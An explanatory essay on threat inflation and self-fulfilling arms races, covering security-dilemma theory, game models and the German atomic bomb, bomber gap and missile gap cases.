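# Threat inflation and self-fulfilling arms races, from the missile gap to AI

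## What threat inflation is and when a feared arms race becomes real

Threat inflation is overstating or overestimating a danger relative to the available evidence. In military affairs the danger is usually a rival's weapons, and governments usually respond by arming against a force the rival does not have. American officials made this mistake in the 1950s, when they credited the Soviet Union first with bombers and then with missiles that it had not built. Critics say the US government has since made the same mistake about Chinese artificial intelligence.

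Many overestimates of a threat only waste money, but some may do more harm. If the rival sees the resulting buildup and arms out of fear, the imagined danger becomes real, and the people who raised the alarm appear to have been right. A self-fulfilling arms race is one that happens only because one side believed it was already happening. It is hard to prove that a race would not have happened otherwise, since states arm for many reasons and a rival that builds after a false alarm may have meant to build anyway.

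### Inflation and ordinary caution

Nobody can count a rival's weapons exactly, so an analyst who makes a pessimistic estimate may only be careful. Governments also have good reason to ask for worst-case estimates, which describe the most a rival could do rather than what it will probably do. It is harder to say where caution becomes inflation. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, proposed four signs of inflation, any one of which is enough, and applied them to the American case for invading Iraq in 2003. The first is a claim that goes beyond anything disinterested experts would accept as plausible. The second is a run of worst-case answers to largely unrelated questions, which honest analysis would rarely produce. The third is a double standard, in which officials scrutinize reassuring intelligence but accept alarming intelligence uncritically.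 The fourth is circular reasoning, as when the Bush administration cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons of mass destruction, and cited the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

In Kaufmann's account, officials knew what policy they wanted and chose the intelligence to fit it. Thrall and Cramer, who edited a volume of essays on the subject, likewise define threat inflation as an effort by elites to create more concern than disinterested analysis would justify. That definition is too narrow for arms races, because sincere error can do the same damage. A rival's planners see the same new missiles whether or not the officials who ordered them believed their own estimates.

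An estimate can also be wrong without being inflated. If the evidence at the time pointed to a large enemy force and the force turned out to be small, the analysts made an honest mistake.

### The security dilemma

Fear can lead states to arm even when nobody exaggerates the threat. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). In a security dilemma, steps one state takes to be safer make another less safe, even if neither wants to attack. Herz argued that where groups live side by side with no authority above them, each has to look after its own safety and so gathers power. The others then feel less safe and prepare for the worst, which gives the first group new cause for worry.

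The historian Herbert Butterfield reached much the same idea at the same time. In a 1950 lecture, *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, he remarked that people in the middle of a fight see only the enemy's sins, while a historian writing long afterwards often finds two half-right parties caught in a "terrible predicament". According to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders overcoming their mutual suspicion, which he called "Hobbesian fear". Herz, however, thought that two adversaries could come to recognise each other's hostile behaviour as a defensive response to their own. If Herz was right, a government that has overestimated a rival has some chance of noticing that its own buildup is provoking that rival, and of stopping it.

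In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis worked out when the dilemma is severe and when it is mild. He observed that a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars. A state that builds warships, however, alarms other states. Before the First World War, the British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis called this position half correct. Germany did build its navy against Britain, but German colonies and merchant shipping were vulnerable to the Royal Navy in any quarrel, as the Germans knew and the British often forgot.

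Jervis attributed much of the problem to two linked failures of empathy. Leaders fail to see that arms they want only for defence may alarm others. When the others arm in response, the same leaders take this as proof of aggression because they see no innocent explanation for it. His example is a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with Senator Tom Connally that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty, and cited the biblical saying that the guilty flee when no man pursues. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection would be evidence of aggressive plans, which is the kind of circular logic Kaufmann counts as threat inflation.

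When both sides reason this way, the result is a spiral in which each side arms because the other has armed and sees the other's defence as aggression.

### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Jervis did not believe that every conflict was a spiral. In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, he contrasted what he called the spiral model with the logic of deterrence. An MIT OpenCourseWare handout, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, compares the two. Both explain how states blunder into war by wrongly predicting how the other side will react, but the two models assume opposite mistakes.

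In the spiral model, one state threatens or punishes another and expects better behaviour. The second state, angry or frightened, behaves worse. The first concludes that it was too gentle and punishes harder, and two states with only minor differences can end up at war. In the deterrence model, the first state makes concessions and expects better behaviour. The second concludes that its threats have worked and makes more threats. By the time the first state decides to stand firm, the second no longer takes its warnings seriously and goes too far.

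So the same buildup deters one kind of rival and alarms the other. If a government doubles its missile force, a rival that was planning an attack sees that it would now fail and gives it up, while a rival that wanted only to be left alone fears being destroyed and orders more missiles. Misjudging which kind of rival one faces is dangerous in either case. Jervis pointed out that the British, partly because of their beliefs about the causes of the First World War, thought Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, and followed a policy that would have suited a Germany content with its borders.

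The MIT handout's main test of a rival is whether it is an aggressor and whether it sees itself as one. Firmness is safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, since such a state is only probing to find out whether anyone has guessed its aims. An aggressor that does not see itself as one experiences firmness as an unprovoked attack, so appeasement may be safer. The handout's example is Germany under Wilhelm II, which forgot each act of aggression as soon as it had committed it. It also matters how legitimate the rival's claims are, how strong it is, and whether a concession would leave it better able to take more.

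Officials who overestimate a rival's arms often also overestimate its ambitions. They then reason from the deterrence model, in which a large buildup is prudent, but the buildup is dangerous if they are wrong about those ambitions.

### When belief matters

A simple game shows when an inflated belief can start an arms race. Two states each decide whether to arm or hold back, without knowing what the other will choose. The numbers below are the value of each outcome to the state that is choosing.

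| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Arm | 3 | 2 |

Both states like mutual restraint best, and the worst outcome for either is to hold back while the other arms. Let *p* be the probability one state assigns to its rival holding back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* on average, and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, that is, if *p* is greater than two-thirds.

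A state that puts the chance of restraint at 70 per cent therefore holds back, since it expects a payoff of 2.8 from restraint and 2.7 from arming. If an alarming estimate lowers that chance to 60 per cent, the state arms (2.4 against 2.6), even if its rival has not changed. The rival has the same payoffs, so once it expects the first state to arm, it arms too. Each ends up with 2 instead of the 4 it would have had if both had held back, and the alarming estimate now looks accurate.

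Jervis called this game the Stag Hunt, after a story by Rousseau. The hunters in the story will all eat well if they trap a stag together, but each will chase a rabbit if he suspects that another hunter is about to.

If the payoff for arming alone rises from 3 to 5, arming is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for any probability *p*. A state then arms even if it is certain that its rival will show restraint, because 5 is better than 4, and it also arms if it is certain that its rival will arm, because 2 is better than 0. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which beliefs about the rival's next move do not change a state's choice. Governments in this position may well hold inflated estimates and may well race, but the estimates do not cause the race and correcting them would not stop it. A self-fulfilling race needs the first kind of game, in which both states prefer mutual restraint to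 a lead. Jervis added a qualification that if the states expect to play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, cooperation can become sensible again, and expectations then matter.

One state's mistaken fear can start an arms race. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) studies a version of the first game in which each state may be either normal or a bad type that arms whatever happens. With the payoffs in the table, restraint can last only if each side puts the chance that the other is a bad type at no more than one-third. Suppose that the rival knows the first state is harmless, but the first state wrongly thinks the rival is probably a bad type. The first state arms, and the rival, expecting this, arms too. In the model, it makes no difference whether the suspicion is well founded, but the rival has to know about it, or it would have no reason to prepare.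 Even two states that trust each other will both arm if each expects the other to. In related models with hidden motives, such as the one in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004), far smaller doubts are enough to set off a race.

Time and good intelligence make a feared arms race less likely to become real. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also consider a version of the game, with the same payoffs, in which one state moves first and the other watches. If the second state observes perfectly, the first can rationally hold back as long as it puts the chance of a bad rival below one-half, rather than the earlier one-third, because a normal rival will see its restraint and return it. This advantage shrinks as misreading becomes more likely, and it disappears once the second state would mistake restraint for arming one time in four. Jervis had made a similar point without a formal model,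 arguing that a state that can survive being cheated has time to wait and see what its rival does. Opponents of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb argued that the United States had that kind of margin even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a while. The programme's supporters thought that a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe, which corresponds to a very low payoff in the top right-hand cell of the table.

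Nobody can observe such numbers directly in a real government, and people who argue about arms races often disagree about which game the two sides were playing.

### Five questions to ask of any case

Telling whether a historical case was a self-fulfilling race or only an overestimate requires answering five questions with evidence about what people knew, ordered and built.

1. *Was the estimate too high?* The test is to compare what officials expected with what the rival turned out to have, as its archives, captured papers or later photographs reveal it. A second comparison, with what the officials could have known when they wrote, shows whether they inflated the threat or made an honest mistake.

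2. *Did it drive the decision?* Dates come first, since a programme that a government approved before the alarm cannot owe its existence to the alarm. Minutes and budget papers help, with the caution that officials like to cite a foreign threat for weapons they want on other grounds. The most telling evidence comes when the estimate falls. If the programme then carries on unchanged, something else was keeping it going.

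3. *Was the buildup larger than the truth called for?* This means working out what a well-informed government would have built, for which the plans that officials rejected and the dissents they overruled are the best guide. The political scientist Charles Glaser speaks of "suboptimal arming" when a state's buildup is poorly matched to its security environment, a term that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, borrows for its warning about mistaken sprints towards new weapons. Some overestimates fail this test, because they lead to forces that the country needed anyway.

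4. *Did the rival respond to it?* The rival's own records carry the most weight here, above all any in which its leaders discuss the buildup and then order something. The kind of weapon can also be a clue, if it makes sense only as an answer to the other side's. Timing is weaker evidence, because large weapons take years to develop and a missile that appears after an alarm may have been on the drawing board before it.

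5. *Would the rival have done the same anyway?* Signs that it would include a programme already under way, other enemies to arm against, a powerful arms industry at home, or a settled aim of matching the first state whatever the first state did.

A race is self-fulfilling only if the answers to the first four questions are yes and the answer to the fifth is no. If the first three answers are yes and the fourth is no, the government frightened itself and wasted its money. The fifth question seldom has a clear answer, and often the evidence shows at most that the rival built sooner, or built more, than it otherwise would have. Theory gives some reason to expect this. Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote the political scientist Andrew Kydd's conclusion that tragic spirals between states that want only security are probably a small share of observed conflicts. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think the share may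 be larger when states face each other repeatedly and cannot tell whether the other side misread their last move.

### The German atomic bomb, 1939–1945

The fear of a German atomic bomb is a good first test case because it was so reasonable. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin at the end of 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, prepared with the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that extremely powerful bombs might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. According to the Bulletin, most of the scientists who pressed for an American bomb did so because they could not let the Nazis have a monopoly on such a weapon.

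In June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the physicists working on the bomb thought it would take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and the raw materials and manpower were needed for other weapons. That summer the United States Army was setting up the Manhattan Project, which by 1944 was taking 0.4 per cent of American gross domestic product.

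The Allies did not learn until late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a nuclear weapon. An intelligence unit called the Alsos mission followed Allied armies across Europe to look for German nuclear work. In Strasbourg that November, its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, went through the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker and found that the German project had not yet got a reactor running.

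The American project continued anyway. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of the year because he had joined to counter the German danger, which had gone. Hardly anyone followed him. Japan had already replaced Germany as the target. Two months before the Strasbourg discovery, Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that they might use the bomb against the Japanese. The money already spent was another reason to continue. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the war mobilisation office, warned Roosevelt that there would be a reckoning if a project that had cost nearly two billion dollars produced nothing.

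On the first question, the estimate was too high from the middle of 1942 at the latest. This was hardly threat inflation, because the scientists could learn so little about the German programme. The Bulletin lists the project among its mistaken sprints, but still judges that the scientists were "surely right" to press for it in 1942. The fear clearly drove the decision to begin, but it cannot explain the decision to continue, since the programme went on after the fear had gone. As for size, the Bulletin argues that the Manhattan Project was not needed to deter Hitler from using a nuclear weapon and did not deter him. That is a fair verdict if the project is judged only against Germany, but whether the bomb was worth building for use against Japan is a separate argument.

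The payoffs help explain why the project continued after its original reason was gone. Many of the scientists would have preferred that nobody have the bomb. They were in the first kind of game, in which news about Germany should have changed the decision to build it. For a government in the middle of a world war, sole possession of a decisive weapon was arguably worth more than mutual restraint. That is the second kind of game, in which the Strasbourg papers made little difference.

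Germany did not race in response, and could hardly have done so, because the Manhattan Project was secret. The German physicists whom the British were holding in August 1945 were astonished by the news of Hiroshima. A spiral needs a rival that knows about the buildup, and the state that knew about this one was an ally, the Soviet Union, whose spies reported on the project during the war. Stalin's government had a small programme by 1943, turned it into a crash effort after Hiroshima, and tested a bomb in August 1949.

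The Bulletin argues that without the American sprint the Soviet Union could not have stolen the secrets and built its own bomb so quickly. This is persuasive as a claim about speed, but it is harder to argue that there would have been no Soviet bomb at all, because the discovery of fission was public and Soviet physicists understood what it implied. The race against Germany that Einstein and Szilard feared never took place. Their mistake about Germany probably brought forward by some years a race with the Soviet Union, which had hardly figured in their fears.

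## The bomber gap, 1954–1958

In the 1950s, a heavy bomber was designed to fly from one superpower to the other, drop a nuclear weapon and return. The United States had the B-36 and, from 1955, the jet-powered B-52. It could also send shorter-range medium bombers from bases in Europe. The Soviet Union had no bases near North America, and its medium bombers could reach most American targets only on one-way missions. The danger to American cities therefore seemed to depend on how many heavy bombers the Soviet Union would build, and American intelligence had almost no way of finding out.

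### What observers saw

Analysts relied heavily on Soviet parades. On 1 May 1954 a single new four-engine jet bomber flew over Moscow. Western intelligence first called it the Type 37 and later the Bison. Five days later, a CIA briefing for the National Security Council, *May Day Parade* (1954), treated one aircraft as no reason to change the estimates of Soviet heavy bombers.

The following April, observers at the parade rehearsals saw ten Bisons flying together. *May Day* (1955), another council briefing, held by the National Security Archive, sets out what the Air Force inferred. If ten could fly at once, at least 17 must exist, so the factory must have started production in August 1954, about a year earlier than expected. At that pace it would finish 55 by the end of 1955. The Air Force then assumed that output would rise to a peak of 13 a month, which gave 247 Bisons by the end of 1957.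 Before the sighting, analysts had expected only 50 in service by the middle of 1957.

The best-known episode came in July, at the Aviation Day display in Moscow. According to the CIA's own history, *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the same ten Bisons apparently flew round the reviewing stand in different formations and looked like at least twenty. Since an air force never has all its aircraft fit to fly, analysts took twenty in the air to mean as many as forty in all. The ten were probably the only Bisons then in existence. The show also included three turboprop Bears, a second type of heavy bomber, which made a large building programme look even more likely.

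Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012) treats the flypast as a classic case of deterrence at little expense. However, in CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* (1957), the intelligence agencies considered whether Moscow had tricked them into an overestimate and thought this unlikely. They pointed out that competent observers had seen 22 Bisons and 12 Bears in the air together on 26 April 1956, and that the Soviet government had passed up easy ways of making the force look bigger. The July trick may well have happened, but it came three months after the Air Force had begun revising its figures, and even a perfect trick would explain only a supposed fleet of forty, whereas forecasts soon ran to several hundred.

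### From a few aircraft to eight hundred

The forecasts appeared in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), which set out the agreed judgements of the US intelligence agencies and recorded any dissents. In March 1956 the agencies believed that the Soviet Union had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears, and forecast that it would have 400 Bisons and 300 Bears in service by mid-1959. They admitted that they lacked the intelligence to estimate the planned size of the force with any confidence. They instead reasoned that Soviet leaders would think it essential to be able to strike the United States and, because missiles would not be ready in time, would put substantial effort into long-range bombers.

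Analysts based their forecasts on factory capacity. They could roughly judge the floor space of Soviet aircraft plants, and they knew from American experience how much a plant of a given size could produce once its workforce had practice. This method shows how many bombers a country could build if it gave the space to bombers, but not whether it will. CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the Continental US in Mid-1960* (January 1957) raised the forecast to 500 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1960. The agencies described this as within Soviet production capacity, though Moscow would have to turn more factories over to heavy bombers.

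The Army's intelligence chief dissented. To get from 40 Bisons to 500 by mid-1960, the Soviet Union would have to add more than ten a month, but the evidence showed two or three a month, a rate that had hardly changed for some time. He proposed a range of 180 to 500 Bisons and 240 to 300 Bears. The top of his range was the most he thought the factories could achieve, yet the other agencies called the same figure probable in the official forecast. The intelligence chiefs of the State Department, the Navy and the Joint Staff joined him in wanting a warning that Moscow might put less effort into bombers than assumed.

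The forecasts then fell quickly. John Eisenhower, the president's son and a White House aide, compared the 1957 and 1958 NIEs in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. The table shows his figures alongside the earlier forecasts.

| Forecast for | Made in March 1956 or January 1957 (bombers only) | Made in the 1957 NIE (bombers and tankers) | Made in the December 1958 NIE (bombers and tankers) |
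|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | – | 90–150 | – |
| 1958 | – | 150–250 | 100–125 |
| 1959 | 700 | 250–450 | 100–150 |
| 1960 | 800 | 400–600 | 100–200 |
| 1961 | – | 400–600 | 150–250 |
| 1962 | – | 400–600 | 200–300 |
| Most the Soviet Union ever had | 150 | 200 | 200 |

The last row comes from Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst of Soviet forces. His *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* puts the peak at 150 heavy bombers, plus 50 built as tankers to refuel others in flight. The early forecasts were therefore about five times too high, and the Army's lowest figure, 420, was nearly three times too high.

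### The Air Force, the Senate and the B-52

Each armed service had the main responsibility for intelligence on its Soviet counterpart, so the Air Force, which wanted more bombers, took the lead in estimating Soviet bomber numbers. Garthoff says the CIA at first accepted the Air Force's projections. The Air Force tended to stay at the high end afterwards. When the 1957 NIE projected 400 to 600 aircraft for 1960, the Air Force argued that the figure should cover only bombers, with tankers in addition, while the Army and the Joint Staff thought it was too high.

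Even the Air Force chief of staff, General Nathan Twining, had little information about Soviet long-range bomber production. After visiting the Soviet Union in 1956, he told President Eisenhower in *Report From the Chief of Staff of the United States Air Force* that his party had met "a blank wall" on the subject.

The alarm was already public by then. In May 1955, *New Russian Planes*, an article in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, reported an American magazine's complaint that civilian leaders in Washington were misreading the intelligence. By the magazine's own figures, the United States had about 30 B-52s against at least 10 comparable Soviet aircraft, and about 1,500 B-47 medium bombers against at least 50. Even people who feared a gap were describing an American lead, and their fear was about forecasts of future strength.

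In the spring of 1956, Stuart Symington, a Missouri Democrat who had been the first Secretary of the Air Force, chaired Senate subcommittee hearings on air power. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the Strategic Air Command's bombers, told the senators that the Soviet Union was on course to overtake the United States in long-range bombers within a few years. Eisenhower thought such threats inflated and worried more about budget deficits, and he was heavily criticized for it. His administration still asked for money that spring to speed up B-52 production. Congress then gave the Air Force over $900 million more than he had requested, chiefly for the same purpose, and he signed the bill in early July.

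### The U-2 flights

In the same week the United States acquired a much better source, the U-2, a reconnaissance plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach. Eisenhower wanted the CIA rather than the Air Force to run the flights, according to a 1996 BBC programme transcribed on the pilots' forum PPRuNe. A U-2 first crossed the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956. CANDE Museum's *The End of the Bomber Gap*, a text credited to the CIA, counts five flights over Soviet territory by 10 July. By the end of August the photo interpreters could show that the Air Force's claim of almost 100 Bisons was wrong.

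The highest estimate came in January 1957, more than four months after the interpreters had finished the work that the museum's text treats as the end of the controversy. The forecast rested on what analysts thought Moscow needed, and photographs of airfields could disprove a fleet of 100 bombers but not a plan to build 500 more. In May 1957 Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimating office, wrote a memorandum, listed in the library catalogue AGGB-Katalog, on whether to revise the heavy bomber figures early. According to Garthoff, the gap had dwindled away by 1958 because CIA analysts studied U-2 pictures of the aircraft factories along with other technical intelligence. They could now see what the plants were producing, whereas they had previously worked from the plants' capacity.

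The public heard none of this because Eisenhower could not publish the photographs without admitting that American aircraft were flying over Soviet territory without permission. When Moscow protested about the first flights, the State Department replied that no American military aircraft had been involved, which was literally true because the U-2 belonged to the CIA. Most of the senators who had voted for the extra money had no way to learn that the case for it was collapsing. The secrecy did lasting harm because it made Eisenhower look complacent and let the critics who had been wrong about bombers keep their credibility.

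### Did the false alarm make Moscow build?

The estimate was plainly too high. Whether it was inflated, meaning higher than the evidence at the time supported, depends on the date. In March 1956 the agencies had little evidence and admitted it, and their error looks mostly honest. By January 1957 they knew that Bison output was two or three a month and had U-2 photographs of the airfields, but they still raised the forecast. Garthoff describes a general bias among estimators, who believed that an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only lead to more defense than necessary.

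The alarm only partly drove the American decision. Gorton (1980) notes in *The Evolution of Soviet Strategic Arms, 1945-1972* that the B-52 was already in service in June 1955 and that the great expansion of the Strategic Air Command had begun with the Korean War. The American bomber fleet eventually passed 2,500 aircraft, but most were B-47s that the Air Force had ordered for other reasons. The bomber gap did speed up the B-52 programme, and the money followed the hearings closely enough to make the link convincing. But Boeing kept delivering B-52s until 1962, four years after the estimate had collapsed, so the Air Force clearly had other reasons for wanting them.

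It is harder to estimate how many B-52s a well-informed government would have bought, because the American and Soviet bomber fleets would not have fought each other. The United States needed enough bombers to get through Soviet defences and destroy their targets after a surprise attack on American bases. A larger Soviet fleet could have done more damage to those bases, but the American fleet did not need to match it in size. With 150 Soviet heavy bombers on the way instead of 800, the case for rushing was weak. Eisenhower's smaller request is the best available guide to how many B-52s an accurate forecast would have justified, though even that may have been too high, since he made it while the inflated forecast still stood.

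The Soviet Union did not race to build bombers. According to the CIA history, it built fewer than 100 Bisons, though some later counts come nearer to 125, and kept about 100 Bears in service. The history also says that Moscow had decided by the late 1950s at the latest to concentrate on intercontinental missiles. Similarly, CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies, 1958-1963* (December 1958) estimated that Soviet leaders had probably decided within the last year or so against a rapid build-up with their existing heavy bombers.

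The production figures cast doubt on the explanation that Moscow had planned a huge bomber force and then changed its mind. Output had been flat at two or three Bisons a month before January 1957, so there was no large build-up to cancel. The CIA history also says that Moscow never regarded the Bison as satisfactory and never showed the interest in heavy bombers that the West assumed. The Soviet air force had traditionally served the army, and while the agencies were overestimating its heavy bombers, they were underestimating its medium bombers, which suited a war in Europe or Asia. The preference for missiles was probably the reason bomber production never grew, rather than a late reversal. The idea of a reversal was convenient for the estimators because it implied that their forecasts of 1956 and 1957 had been sound when they made them.

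American air defences may have helped close the gap, but buying more B-52s did not. The March 1956 estimators noted that Soviet bombers would have to penetrate steadily improving defences, and that Moscow's view of those defences would affect which weapons it chose. American radar stations and interceptors made missiles look like better value than bombers. But Soviet work on intercontinental missiles had begun under Stalin, who died in March 1953, more than a year before the first Bison flew over Red Square, so American defences can at most have strengthened an existing preference.

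Gorton takes a darker view, arguing that American fears of a bomber gap and then a missile gap produced a force so large that the Soviet Union faced a real gap of its own. He asserts this in a master's thesis based mainly on secondary sources, without showing that the B-52 increase led to any Soviet decision. The claim fails for bombers alone, because Moscow could have responded to the B-52s with a comparable bomber force and did not. His argument is stronger if the bombers and missiles are treated as one buildup, since the Soviet Union did eventually build a very large missile force.

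American intelligence was poorly placed to notice any such effect. Garthoff writes that estimators treated Soviet intentions and forces as fixed facts to discover, and almost never considered that the Soviet Union might be reacting to American programmes, including those their own estimates had helped to justify. He traces this partly to a habit of seeing Soviet aims as mainly offensive. Until the late 1950s and early 1960s, the agencies could not say plainly that Soviet leaders had defensive reasons for arming.

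## The missile gap, 1957–1961: how the estimates went wrong

In late August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a land-based missile able to reach the other superpower's territory. Nobody had a defence against such a weapon. On 4 October a rocket from the same test range, at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit, and a much heavier satellite followed a month later. Americans had worried for two years about Soviet bombers that did not exist, but the Soviet Union had now launched working long-range rockets.

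That November a committee of outside experts gave President Eisenhower the secret Gaither Report, which warned that a surprise attack could destroy American bombers on the ground. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, tried to add to the alarm. Soviet statements had exaggerated the missile programme since January 1957, and in February 1959 he declared that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. In a once-secret history reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter found that their colleagues had accepted this claim as fact in a paper of June 1959.

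The missile gap was the belief that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. In mid-1961, when American forecasters had expected the danger to be greatest, the Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers.

### Five hundred missiles

In November 1968 Howard Stoertz, who had been the Soviet specialist on the staff that drafted the National Intelligence Estimates, reviewed the missile gap for his superiors. He thought the agencies had "grossly overestimated" the Soviet ICBM force and had not found their mistake until 1961. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) preserves his summary. The table lists the forecasts he singled out and others from the same years. The last column gives the count that Parkinson and Potter took from later analysis of the whole Soviet programme.

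| Forecast made | What the agencies forecast | For | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 missiles possible | mid-1960 to mid-1962 | 4 in 1960 and 1961, 38 in 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers probable | mid-1961 | 4 |
| February 1960 | 350–450 launchers probable | mid-1963 | 91 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers | mid-1961 | 4 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers | September 1961 | 4 in mid-1961 |
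| September 1961 | 75–125 launchers | mid-1963 | 91 |

Accounts differ on where the figure of 500 came from. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird also reprint, traces it to a November 1957 estimate that Moscow would reach that number by the end of 1962, or by the end of 1961 with a crash programme. He relied on a 1963 government memorandum. The summary of the November estimate in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1957) mentions only about ten prototypes, which might be ready in 1959 or a little earlier.

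The number certainly appears a month later, in CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957). The agencies expected the first ten missiles to be in service between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They thought Moscow could have 100 about a year after that, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten, between mid-1960 and mid-1962. Stoertz dated the 500 to between mid-1960 and mid-1961, leaving out the three-year case.

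The agencies described 500 as an arbitrary definition of a "substantial" force. According to Kaplan, Air Force analysts had earlier calculated that the Soviet Union would need about 500 bombers to hit all its American targets, and when the bombers failed to appear, the analysts replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the figure. The January 1957 forecast of 500 Bisons fits his account, but the switch was less abrupt than he suggests. In November 1957 the agencies were still forecasting several hundred heavy bombers, so for a time they expected Moscow to build both fleets.

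US intelligence analysts had very little evidence about Soviet ICBMs. By December 1957 they knew of four launches from Tyuratam, two of which had carried satellites. The Joint Staff's intelligence chief believed that the ICBM test programme proper had not yet started. CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957), a briefing paper from the same week, reported that his colleagues had nevertheless moved their estimated date for the first operational missiles from 1960–61 to 1958–59.

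The agencies then kept pushing back the date by which they expected the Soviet Union to have 500 missiles. CIA (1959) put it in 1962, or possibly 1961, and in February 1960 they moved it to mid-1963 or later.

### What Moscow could build and what it would build

The December 1957 forecast was a worst-case estimate. The agencies worked out how quickly the Soviet Union could make missiles, finish launching sites and train crews, and said that at that rate it "could" reach 500 missiles. In the same estimate they also said they believed Soviet leaders gave ICBMs an extremely high priority, perhaps amounting to a crash programme, and would build a large force as rapidly as possible. A reader who accepted both statements had no reason to treat 500 as only an upper limit.

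In early 1959 Neil McElroy, the Secretary of Defense, testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three missiles for every American one. A year later his successor, Thomas Gates, told a House committee that there was no missile gap, because intelligence officers were now asking what the Soviet Union intended to do rather than what it could do. The change looked to the administration's critics like a trick to hide the danger. Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing on 29 January 1960 by saying that his committees meant to find out why the method had changed. Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, answered that his analysts also had new evidence, which helped them understand Soviet decisions.

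Analysts were now asking the right question, but their estimate for mid-1961 was still 35 to 50 times too high. They knew almost nothing about Soviet plans, so they worked out what a Soviet leader ought to want. As Stoertz summarised the reasoning, American bombers and the first American missiles stood unprotected in the open, but by about 1962 many of the missiles would be in hardened shelters, so Moscow would gain most from having a large force in 1961. The analysts therefore expected one that year, repeating the mistake they had made about Soviet bombers.

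### Missiles that nobody had found

Every month without a sign of Soviet ICBM bases should have lowered the forecast. According to Stoertz, it fell slowly because the estimators decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean there was no deployment. That was sensible while Americans could see very little of the Soviet Union, but analysts kept to this reasoning after the evidence had begun to point the other way.

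The small number of Soviet missile tests was the earliest sign that the estimates were too high. A panel of outside missile experts, named after its member Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft, expected 20 to 30 Soviet ICBM tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but there had been only 15 by late August. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was "deliberate" rather than a crash effort, and the agencies adopted this view. A few months earlier, however, CIA analysts had kept their date for the first operational missiles despite the small number of tests, partly because they suspected that the Soviet Union tested missiles in a way they had not expected. The shortage could as easily have been a sign of a smaller programme.

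In the spring of 1960 a working group examined about 95 suspected Soviet launch sites and could confirm only the test range, with four others possible. Using advice from American contractors, a CIA analyst estimated that a force of 500 missiles would take up to half a million construction workers and many factories. Parkinson and Potter write that analysts could explain away the missing bases, since the U-2 spy plane had not photographed most of the country, but not the missing workers. That year the intelligence agencies admitted, in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, that they had identified no operational unit outside the test range. They still thought that factories were producing ICBMs in series, because enough time had passed since the first tests and most of the tests had gone well.

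A failed search for missile bases is stronger evidence against a large force when the search has covered more of the likely areas. The bases that American satellites found in 1961 probably had eight launchers each, so a force of 150 launchers would have needed about 19 bases. For a rough calculation, suppose that those bases were scattered at random across the likely areas. If cameras had covered a tenth of the areas, the chance of missing all 19 would be 0.9¹⁹, or about one in seven, so a failed search would prove little. If cameras had covered half, the chance would be 0.5¹⁹, or about one in 500,000.

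According to Kaplan, the intelligence chiefs of the Strategic Air Command argued that the Soviet Union had already deployed its missiles and was hiding them in barn silos, medieval monasteries and odd buildings in remote places, a theory that no search could disprove.

### A buildup that did not come smoothly

Analysts also assumed that once the Soviet Union had a working missile, it would build more at a steadily rising rate. The SS-6, the missile it tested in 1957, was powerful and reliable and kept flying for years as a space rocket, but it made a poor weapon. It weighed about 500,000 pounds, used supercooled fuel that crews could not leave in the tanks for long, and needed huge launching pads with their own railway lines. The Soviet Union deployed it at only one operational base.

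U.S. intelligence agencies concluded in September 1961 that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few SS-6 missiles and move quickly to a smaller missile. If so, Moscow had settled on a small force around the time American forecasts were highest. Analysts had mistaken the continued SS-6 tests for preparation for wide deployment.

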